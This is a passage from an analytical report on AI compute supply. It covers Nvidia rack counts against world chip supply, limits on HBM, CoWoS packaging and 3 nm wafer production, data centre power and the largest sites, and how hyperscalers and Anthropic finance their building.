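| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 16,800 | 2,373,000 | 141 |

In the year to the third quarter of 2024, the number of racks grew 2.7× and the average rack became slightly slower, because many racks held H20s. Over the next year, Nvidia's new capacity grew 2.9× while the average rack became 5.6 times as fast. Rack speed therefore grew faster than supply, and the number of racks fell by half. If each older rack had held 16 chips, the number would have fallen by about two thirds.

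The fall in the number of racks didn't cause a shortage of computing power. Nvidia sold almost the same number of chips, each with more silicon, and put more than twice as many in each cabinet. The number of racks matters mainly to companies that make parts for every rack, such as cabinets and power shelves. They could have sold fewer units in a year when the supply of computing power nearly tripled, though each unit for a denser rack costs more.

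Such a fall can't continue while the rack stays at 72 chips. Once Blackwell has replaced the older servers, the number of racks grows at the same rate as the number of Nvidia's chips. The November results suggest the number of racks is growing again. Revenue was 2.5 times the 2025 average, and Vera Rubin made up less than a fifth of it, so higher prices can't explain the whole increase.

### The newest rack against world supply

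Most claims about rack growth compare Nvidia's newest model with an older one, not the average rack with last year's average. Supply grew much faster in 2023 than later, so a fair test has to measure rack growth and supply growth over the same period. The table does this with yearly growth rates at 8 bits. The supply rates for periods ending in autumn 2026 assume that Epoch AI's trend of 2.5× a year continued to the end of the period.

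| From | To | Newest rack | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, early 2023 | GB200, late 2024 | 2.6× | 4.3× |
| H100, early 2023 | Vera Rubin, autumn 2026 | 2.4× | 3.2× |
| GB200, late 2024 | Vera Rubin, autumn 2026 | 2.0× | 2.5× |
| GB300, mid-2025 | Vera Rubin, autumn 2026 | 2.7× | 2.5× |

Supply grows faster than computing power per rack in every row but the last. That row starts just before a large jump and leaves out the previous step, from GB200 to GB300, which added no computing power at 8 bits. The rack's lead there is also too small to mean much, since its rate would fall to 2.4× if Nvidia had shipped the first GB300 racks two months earlier.

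Epoch AI's sales data start in 2022, so they offer no match for the rack's growth since the A100 of 2020.

The choice of number format can reverse the result. If we measure each generation in its shortest format, computing power per rack grew 2.9× a year from the H100 to Vera Rubin, faster than the 2.5× for world supply. But that comparison uses 4-bit speeds for the new rack and 8-bit speeds for the world's chips. The periods also differ, since the rack trend starts in 2023 and the supply trend in 2024.

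The rack's lead disappears if we measure supply in the shortest format too. A B200 is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and a B300 is three times as fast. Counting these two chips at their 4-bit speed and every other chip at its 8-bit speed raises sales in the third quarter of 2025 from 3.9 million H100-equivalents to 7.5 million. Nvidia sold no Blackwell chips a year earlier, so that quarter's total stays at 1.4 million. By this measure, supply grew 5.5× in a year instead of 2.9×.

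At 16 bits, computing power per rack has grown 1.9× a year since the H100, so the rack falls further behind world supply. Supply at 16 bits grew about as fast as at 8 bits until Rubin arrived.

The 4-bit comparison suits operators that already run their models at 4 bits. The 8-bit figures are better for forecasting how much computing AI developers will have, because the counts of world supply already use that format.

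### Comparing real work

Comparing racks by throughput instead of peak speed hardly changes the result for training, because the GB200 rack's throughput gain over the H100 rack in Meta's simulations was close to its gain in peak speed. Supply still grew faster than rack performance over the same period.

For AI agents with long contexts, capacity per rack may have grown faster than world supply. Combining the single-chip ratios from Epoch AI's index of agentic inference suggests that a Vera Rubin rack has about 40 times the capacity of a rack of 32 H200s. Nvidia began selling the H200 in 2024, so this implies growth of 4× to 5× a year, or slightly more, depending on the month.

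The closest figures for world supply growth are the 4.6× rise in total agentic capacity in the year to mid-2026 and the 3.3× rise in the capacity added each quarter. Agentic capacity per rack therefore probably grew faster than new capacity over the whole period from the H200 to Rubin. That lead came from the switch to Blackwell. From GB300 to Vera Rubin, capacity per rack grew only about 1.9× a year.

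Benchmarks on real hardware show even larger gains for some racks. These results can help a buyer choose between two racks, but we can't use them to judge whether racks are outgrowing supply, because nobody has run the same test on a sample of the world's chips.

The number of racks sold could fall again if Nvidia introduces the 144-chip Kyber rack. If every customer switched within a year, Nvidia would have to sell twice as many chips to keep the number of racks steady. In the first nine months of 2025, it sold only 1.25 times as many chips as a year before. A slower switch or faster growth in chip production could prevent the fall.

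## What holds back the production of AI chips?

An AI chip needs processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many chips the industry can finish. Packaging was the scarcest of the three in early 2025, and HBM was by the end of that year. In 2026 HBM stayed scarce, and TSMC also ran short of capacity for the newest processor dies. New factories take years to build, and the two largest Korean memory makers expect supply to stay tight until at least 2028.

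### From silicon wafer to working rack

Production starts at TSMC with a logic wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. TSMC builds the circuits of several dozen processor dies on it, layer by layer, which usually takes three months or more. The company names each generation of its manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), though the number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are made with a process from the 5 nm family, while its Vera Rubin chips and Google's TPU v7 use the newer 3 nm process.

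SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. TSMC cuts the logic wafer into dies and packages them with the memory. Its packaging process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring. This layer also comes from a wafer, so analysts count packaging capacity in wafers per month. Server makers then mount the finished chips on circuit boards and assemble the boards into racks.

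| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Making the logic wafer | three months or more |
| Testing and cutting it | 1–4 weeks |
| Packaging with HBM, final assembly and tests | about 8 weeks |
| Building the rack, delivery and installation | 3–6 months |

The times for cutting and packaging are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last row is the range it considered when estimating how many chips were already running. In total, a chip takes roughly eight months to a year to go from blank wafer to working rack. Even if every supplier had spare capacity, wafers started in January would add little computing power before the autumn.

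Some dies and packages fail their tests, so TSMC has to start with more silicon than the finished chips contain:

logic wafers = chips / (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Yield is the share of manufactured parts that work. Epoch AI puts die yields at 50 to 85% for the most advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies and 70% of them work. The 42 working dies are enough for 21 two-die chips, and about 20 of those work after packaging if the packaging yield is 95%. A million working chips would then need about 50,000 wafers. A failed package is expensive because TSMC usually has to throw away the HBM along with the dies.

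The scarcest input limits how many AI chips can be made. If suppliers have enough good dies for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and HBM for 7 million, they can finish 7 million. More logic wafers would not raise that number. Chip designers can raise it only by finding more HBM or putting less of it in each chip.

### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI estimated what share of the world's supply of each input went into chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by the parts needed per chip, with an allowance for failures. It also counted unsold and half-finished chips in Nvidia's and AMD's accounts, since these use up parts too. It then divided the total by world supply in the weeks when production would have used those parts.

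Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by estimated prices of $17,500 to $20,000 per wafer, then adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. It used memory makers' revenue to estimate the supply of HBM. For packaging, it used analysts' reports because TSMC doesn't publish its capacity.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each input a low, a middle and a high value and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picked a random value for every input within its range, calculated each designer's share of supply, and repeated this 10,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the uncertainty range. Because the simulation picks each value independently, the range may be too narrow if several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

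Epoch AI has published two sets of results for 2025, a yearly estimate and a more detailed quarterly one:

| Input | Four designers' share, yearly estimate | Quarterly version |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging (CoWoS) | over 90% | about 87% |
| HBM, by value | over 90% | about 90% |
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | about 12% | about 10% |

The two versions assume different timing. The yearly one, for example, assumes that TSMC makes the dies 16 weeks before a chip ships, while the quarterly one counts a wafer when TSMC finishes it, about 10 weeks before the chip ships. The difference doesn't affect Epoch AI's main conclusion that packaging and HBM limited production in 2025 and logic wafers mostly did not.

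AI's share of the supply of each input measures how much more AI chip designers could get by taking capacity from other buyers. In 2025, they could gain very little CoWoS packaging or HBM this way, but a lot of logic wafers. A high share doesn't prove a shortage, because few other products use CoWoS or HBM, and AI chips would use most of the supply even in a glut.

The quarterly results show when each input was tightest:

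| Quarter | Share of packaging | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | about 85% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging constraint eased because TSMC expanded capacity quickly. HBM supply tightened mainly because each new chip used more of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in an H100. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, while the whole market roughly doubled from $18 billion to $35 billion.

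Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM in late 2024, before American export restrictions took effect that December, so the low HBM share at the time doesn't mean that memory was plentiful. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that month. Once the restrictions applied, much of that supply went to American chip designers.

Epoch AI is more confident in its yearly figures than its quarterly ones. The 97% is one of the less certain numbers because it depends on how much HBM Nvidia had in storage at the end of the year. The yearly figures agree well with other estimates. TrendForce, a market research firm, put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. The estimates for Google's packaging differ more. The bank J.P. Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI 81,000, possibly because J.P. Morgan included chips for other customers.

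### How fast packaging has grown

TSMC's packaging capacity grew about fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. The growth rates below use the middle of each range.

| End of | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4× |

These figures show capacity at the end of each year, but a year's output depends on the average capacity during it. If capacity rises steadily, the average doubled in 2025 and grows about 1.6× in 2026. For the computing power of new chips to keep growing 2.5× a year, each packaging wafer in 2026 would have to yield about 1.6 times as much computing power as in 2025. That looks achievable because a Rubin chip has two processor dies, like a B300, but 3.5 times the 8-bit speed, so even a partial switch to Rubin could provide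 most of the gain.

Packaging can still hold back a particular company. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. In October 2026 TSMC's finance chief said that demand for CoWoS remained strong and TSMC would make sure customers had enough, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

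Larger packages may make packaging scarce again. TSMC mass-produces packages five times the size of the largest die its machines can print, and it is developing versions nine and 14 times that size. Only a handful of the largest version would fit on one wafer. The number of packages could therefore fall even while capacity in wafers per month rose, although each package would do more computing.

### The shortage of 3 nm wafers

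TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at only about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC exceeds 100% partly by postponing maintenance. CNAS concludes that chip production replaced electricity in 2026 as the tightest limit on AI data centres in general, though the tightest limit varies by company.

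This shortage exists even though AI chips used only 10 to 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. That figure doesn't show the pressure on 3 nm supply because it combines 3 nm with 5 nm, the family that includes Blackwell, the main AI chip of 2025. Nvidia moved to 3 nm with Rubin and Google with the TPU v7, but Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers together. The figure also leaves out the conventional processors and network chips in AI data centres, which need advanced wafers too.

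C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Customers have booked its newest process, 2 nm, through 2028.

TSMC has still managed to increase output after its production lines filled up. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3 nm process brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). If wafers made up about 85% of total sales, as they did at the end of 2025, 3 nm revenue was roughly $13 billion, up from $6.6 billion a year earlier and $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when the lines were already full. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but TSMC has also been converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and getting more wafers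 out of its existing factories.

### Why the factories came late

TSMC and the largest memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off a boom in AI spending. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, mainly because the machines need clean rooms, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The factories that would have eased the shortage in 2026 therefore needed funding in 2023 and 2024, when investment was low.

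CNAS blames the low investment on fear of a glut. During the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders, then couldn't get enough chips when sales recovered. Many buyers responded by ordering more than they needed, to be sure of getting some. Chip manufacturers built capacity for these inflated orders and ended up with idle factories and heavy losses.

Memory makers had even more reason to be cautious about expanding. When memory is scarce, high prices encourage every producer to build factories, which tend to open together after demand has cooled. Such cycles have cut the number of large producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. The remaining three were losing money on memory in 2023, when they would have had to start building.

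TSMC faces a similar risk. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. TSMC keeps some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI orders fall.

Long-term contracts could make memory makers less cautious. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees sales agreed years ahead replacing the industry's usual cycle of booms and slumps, for now. SK hynix's contracts usually run for five years and include deposits and an agreed price range, according to 董 (2026) in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Deposits make it more expensive for customers to order twice what they need, so these orders should reflect demand better than those of 2021 did.

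### Why HBM uses so much silicon

A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, the memory in phones and PCs. HBM is also DRAM, but it has to move data much faster, so each die needs thousands of vertical connections through the silicon and extra circuits to drive them. These take up area that could otherwise store data.

Stacking also creates waste. A stack contains eight, 12 or more dies, and a single bad die or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of success, for example, 85% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 78% of 12-layer stacks. Manufacturers keep their real yields secret.

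Suppose memory factories make 100 wafers, 20 for HBM and 80 for ordinary DRAM. Moving another 20 wafers to HBM doubles its output but cuts ordinary DRAM by a quarter. If HBM takes 3.5 times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, total memory output falls by 17%. This is one reason the AI boom has raised memory prices for everyone. Some kinds of DRAM cost more than seven times as much at the end of 2025 as at the start.

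Later versions of HBM will need even more silicon. Samsung expects the two generations after the current HBM4 to have larger dies and many more layers of metal wiring (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*). Manufacturers used to offset such increases by fitting more data onto each die, but CNAS notes that these gains have stalled over the past decade.

Each new rack also adds to the strain, since a Vera Rubin rack holds about eight times as much HBM as a rack of H100 servers. But computing power has lately grown faster, so the amount of HBM per H100-equivalent has fallen:

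| Chip | HBM (GB) | H100-equivalents | HBM per H100-equivalent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| H200 | 141 | 1 | 141 |
| B300 | 288 | 2.5 | 115 |
| Rubin | 288 | about 8.8 | 33 |

With the same amount of HBM, Nvidia can sell about 3.5 times as much 8-bit computing power in Rubin chips as in B300s. A shortage of HBM therefore limits agents with long contexts more than it limits the world's total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

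Chip designers can also put less memory in each chip. SK hynix said in October that some customers were switching from 12-layer stacks to eight-layer ones to build more chips from a limited supply. The same number of memory dies makes 1.5 times as many eight-layer stacks. Media reports named Nvidia as one of these customers. If the reports are right, some future chips will have the same arithmetic speed as planned but less memory, although larger dies in the next HBM generation could make up much of the loss.

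### When suppliers expect to catch up

| Company | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | December 2025 | supply well short of demand for the foreseeable future |
| TSMC | April 2026 | supply won't meet demand until 2027 |
| SK hynix | October 2026 | demand above supply through 2030 |
| Samsung | October 2026 | memory tight through 2028 |

TSMC's building plans suggest that demand for 3 nm wafers will stay high well beyond 2027. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's earnings call of 15 October, gives these dates for new 3 nm factories:

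| Factory | Start of mass production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its planned size, but it decided on the additional Tainan factory because customers wanted more. The company has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027. To avoid building too much, TSMC has sent staff to American data centres to check on construction and power supply.

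Samsung also manufactures logic chips for other companies, but it has little spare capacity to relieve TSMC. It expects demand for its processes of 8 nm and below to exceed its capacity, according to a second article by 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Samsung has only begun to install equipment at its new factory in Taylor, Texas.

The memory makers have sold much of their future output. SK hynix (2026) reports in its third-quarter results that it has long-term agreements for more than half of its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026) reports that the company also called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029. That claim includes volumes still under negotiation, so the signed agreements are stronger evidence. SK hynix also says customers want more than twice as much HBM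 as it can supply.

Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027. It raised investment in its chip division by 62% in 2026, to 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion), and plans another sharp increase in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Samsung expects the industry's extra spending in 2027 to add little output in 2028, because a new factory takes too long to start producing wafers.

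Suppliers have an interest in predicting long shortages, because expectations of scarcity support their prices and their share prices. SK hynix's shares rose 11% on the day of its forecast. Samsung's fell the next day, and an analyst at Morningstar attributed the drop partly to Samsung's less optimistic view of how long the shortage would last. The forecasts for the next two years still deserve considerable weight, because signed contracts and known construction times support them. A forecast for 2030 is much weaker, because factories approved now could be running by then and demand could change. Zavier Wong, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), warns that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the largest AI companies slowed their spending.

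### How much AI can take from phones and PCs

AI companies don't have to wait for new factories if they can outbid the makers of phones and PCs for existing capacity. They have done this for years and can afford to pay much more. Epoch AI estimates that the parts of an H200 cost about $3,500, while even the older H100 sells for around $25,000. Nvidia could pay twice as much for memory and still make a large profit on each chip.

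Phone makers are much less able to absorb higher prices. Samsung's own phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 because of cost pressure, according to *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026). Analysts cited by CNAS expected the phone market to shrink by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11%. When companies build fewer phones, they leave some memory and silicon for other buyers.

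The four AI chip designers used roughly 390,000 of the world's supply of about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers in 2025, and their spending on logic wafers had more than doubled in a year. If their use doubled every year, it would reach about 780,000 wafers in 2026, 1.6 million in 2027 and 3.1 million in 2028, still below the 2025 supply. But the world made only about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers in 2025, so if all AI chips moved to that process, they would need more than that by 2027.

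Phones also use less of TSMC's capacity than these figures might suggest. They brought in only 21% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing brought in 68%. That category includes AI chips, but also conventional processors and network chips, many of which go into the same data centres. If TSMC moved half of its phone business to high-performance computing, that category would see a one-time gain of about 15%. TSMC is unlikely to move even that much, because of its contracts and its loyalty to Apple.

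Memory leaves even less room for growth, because AI already accounts for more than half of DRAM demand. SK hynix expects the DRAM demand that suppliers can meet to grow by about 25% in 2027. If AI uses 55% of all DRAM today and other buyers cut their purchases by a fifth, AI's supply could grow to about 1.6 times its current level in a year. If other buyers got no memory, it could grow to 2.3 times. The more of the extra memory is HBM, the lower both figures would be, because each gigabyte of HBM displaces three or four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

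## Can power, buildings and money keep up with the chips?

The largest AI data centres have so far grown faster than the supply of chips, but some companies have had chips that they couldn't plug in. In 2026 different executives named chips, memory or power as the tightest limit, and each may have been right about their own company. It is becoming less clear whether money can keep up, because the five biggest builders now spend about as much cash on buildings and equipment as their businesses bring in.

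### From a delivered rack to a working one

A rack needs a building with electricity, cooling and a network before it can run. The developer starts by securing land, permits and a power supply. A grid connection usually requires a high-voltage line to the site and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the building can use.

A developer who can't get a large enough grid connection can generate electricity on site, for example with gas turbines or engines. The largest projects proposed in 2025 were multi-gigawatt campuses that would run their own power plants off the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

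Work on the power supply has to start earliest. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on an earnings call that cloud companies had told him they began working on theirs five to six years earlier (TSMC, 2026).

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Planning the power supply | 5–6 years ahead |
| Empty land to first operation, largest sites | under 2 years |
| Finished roof to first operation | about 5 months |
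| Sale of a chip to its first use | 3–6 months |

These stages overlap, since a developer can order racks while the walls are still going up. When Epoch AI dates sites from satellite images, it assumes they open five months after the roof is finished. In that time, workers fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If there is no sign of cooling or power equipment after 150 days, Epoch AI delays its estimated opening date until there is.

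The wait between sale and use determines how much of the computing power sold is running. If the total sold grows by a factor of *g* a year and each chip waits *m* months, then:

share running = *g*^(−*m*/12)

At the recent growth rate of 2.6× a year, this gives roughly the 80% and 60% mentioned earlier for waits of three and six months, but only 38% for a wait of a year. A lengthening wait slows growth, but a constant one doesn't, because the running stock then follows the total sold a few months later. If the wait rose from three months to six over a year, the running stock would grow only about 2× that year instead of 2.6×.

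### The largest sites

While the computing power of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, its IT power, the electricity available to computing equipment, has grown only 2.3× a year. That means doubling every ten months instead of every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two rates differ because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity:

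computing power = IT power × computing power per kilowatt

3.3× = 2.3× × 1.4×

A gain of 1.4× a year per kilowatt is plausible, because Nvidia's racks improved at about that rate from the H100 to Vera Rubin. But the site trends are based on little data, and the 3.3× figure comes from only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied its estimates at random within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

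At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the five largest sites:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.2 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.8 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.2 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1.1 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1.2 |

Colossus 2 holds both records. Its computing power is almost exactly on the trend line, which reaches about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at that date. Abilene does more computing than New Carlisle with a fifth less electricity, because it uses Nvidia's B300 instead of Amazon's Trainium2.

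Other sites have fallen behind schedule. In June Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents that month, but its *AI data centers updates* dates that step to 19 October. Meta's Prometheus was supposed to pass one million by October but had 770,000 at the end of November. Epoch AI's dates for such sites can be off by about three months either way, so part of the apparent delay may be estimation error.

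Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt during 2026. That figure is for the whole facility's power, which Epoch AI usually estimates by adding 20 to 40% to the IT power for cooling and other equipment. By that estimate, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are well past a gigawatt, Abilene is at about one, and Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are still below it.

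Plans for 2027 and 2028 point to slower growth. In June, Epoch AI expected no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 to open before the second half of 2027. It expected two sites, Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion, to bring the record for the largest site back to its trend after that. In October, it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

Hyperion would still have 3.7 million at the start of 2028 on the June projection, below the trend line's figure of about 5.3 million. Growth from Colossus 2's present size to Hyperion's would be about 2.3× a year, down from 3.3×.

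The slowdown is sharper when measured by IT power. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is 1.8 times the power of Colossus 2 about a year and a half earlier, or growth of 1.5× a year. Developers could still build a larger site than those now planned, since the fastest go from empty land to a working site in less than two years. But Epoch AI reviewed every known candidate in June and thought the record was unlikely to beat its trend through 2028.

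Even a record-sized data center can power only a small share of the new chips. Chip companies sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. At Colossus 2's ratio of 1.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, those chips would need about 17 gigawatts of IT power, or 20 to 24 gigawatts with cooling, which is about twice New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

If new capacity keeps growing 2.5× a year and computing power per kilowatt grows 1.4×, the electricity needed for each year's chips grows about 1.8× a year. More efficient chips therefore help a good deal, but developers would still have to connect nearly twice as much new power each year as the year before.

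### Power or chips?

Executives have disagreed about the main limit, and some have changed their minds. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of GPUs, according to quotations compiled by the investor Tunguz.

By October 2025, Microsoft had chips in storage because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for racks. "It's not a supply issue of chips," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a conversation reported by TechCrunch's *Altman and Nadella need more power for AI*.

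Three months later, Wei told investors he had asked cloud companies about electricity, and they had replied that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first. He said TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no problems so far. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, read this as an admission that the world was short of chips, not power.

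The cloud companies wanted Wei to build more factories, which gave them a motive for that answer. Wei had reason to be skeptical, because he was about to invest more than $50 billion in a year and TSMC would suffer badly if its customers had nowhere to plug in the chips. So his conclusion deserves more weight than the customers' statements, though it mainly describes the large cloud companies he spoke to.

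Other statements from early 2026 are less clear-cut. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, reports without quoting Altman that he saw chips as the limit then but thought energy would probably become the limit by 2027. In the same month, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named power, land and supply chains together as limits.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said in March that the bottleneck had been power in the past, but "Right now, it's memory." He still considered US energy supplies a possible bottleneck, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026).

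Both limits can be real at once because companies hold different amounts of each input. A company can run only as many chips as it has both received and found power for. Here is an invented example, with the chips measured by the power they need:

| | Company A | Company B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings with power (MW) | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Chips delivered (MW) | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Chips running (MW) | 60 | 60 | 120 |

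A's managers complain about a shortage of chips and B's about a shortage of power, and both are right. There are enough chips and buildings in total, but a quarter of each sits idle. Renting can fix some of this if B puts its spare chips in A's buildings.

Electricity is tied to a place. A developer can ship chips from Taiwan to any country that allows them in, but spare grid capacity in Texas doesn't help a site in Virginia. A power shortage therefore tends to hit particular companies and regions, while a shortage of TSMC wafers or memory affects almost every buyer. This supports CNAS's judgement that chips generally became the tighter limit in 2026, though some companies could still have Nadella's problem.

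Expecting a shortage of power or buildings can also help cause a shortage of chips, and vice versa. Suppose a company expects to get only 60 megawatts of power next year, so it orders chips for 60 megawatts, and its suppliers plan their factories around that order. If the grid operator then approves 100 megawatts, the company needs more chips, but a new order takes most of a year to become working racks, and other buyers may have already booked the factories. Similarly, a company that expects too few chips puts off construction, then has nowhere to install the chips when they arrive.

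Leaving chips idle costs more than leaving data centres empty. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of new data centres for Anthropic. Lenders committed about $35 billion for a little over one gigawatt of chips, and about $15 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. The building loans may not cover the full cost, but a gigawatt of idle chips still ties up about three times as much money as a gigawatt of empty buildings, and chips go out of date much sooner. A company that is unsure about its supply should therefore lean towards too much power and too many buildings.

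The longer-term outlook depends on how easily developers can find substitutes. TBPN Digest argues that electricity is the easier problem because it can come from large gas plants or many smaller engines, while no other kind of factory can quickly replace TSMC's. This argument is persuasive for a single site with access to gas, but weaker for an industry that needs almost twice as much new power every year, so Altman's reported forecast for 2027 is still plausible.

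### Spending more than the business brings in

Until recently, the largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, paid for their data centres mainly with their own cash. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting things such as buildings and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before capex.

Epoch AI compared the two for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, using their official filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their combined capex grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The date differs widely between companies:

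| Company | Capex overtakes operating cash flow |
|---|---|
| Oracle | before mid-2026 |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | early 2027 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 |

The date when combined capex exceeds cash flow moves up to a quarter earlier or later depending on where the cash-flow trend starts. In August, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that combined capex had begun to exceed cash flow in the second quarter, which is at the early end of that range.

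The companies are still very profitable. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, so $50 billion spent on chips that last five years reduces profit by $10 billion a year, even though the company pays the full amount upfront. Epoch AI's capex figures leave out new finance leases, under which a company gets equipment now and pays for it over several years, so total commitments are larger than these figures.

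The gap widens quickly once it opens, because capex grows 1.38 times as fast as cash flow each year (1.70 / 1.23). FactSet (2026) expected the five companies to spend more than $690 billion in their 2026 financial years. Suppose that capex and cash flow both start at $700 billion a year and keep to their trends:

| | Capex ($ billion) | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Gap ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
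| Start | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| One year later | 1,190 | 861 | 329 |
| Two years later | 2,023 | 1,059 | 964 |

These are extrapolations, and AI itself might raise cash flow faster. Still, the companies would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year from savings, lenders or shareholders to keep up the pace.

Big technology companies have already started to raise money from investors. Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares and similar securities in June 2026 and sold another $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Meta's shares fell at least 5% after a report that it was considering a share sale to help pay for $125 billion to $145 billion of capital spending. Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

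### How Anthropic borrowed for a gigawatt

AI developers earn much less than the hyperscalers, so they are a harder test of whether investors will keep paying. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt for that plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

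A separate company, set up for the purpose, borrows most of this money from investors, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the racks.

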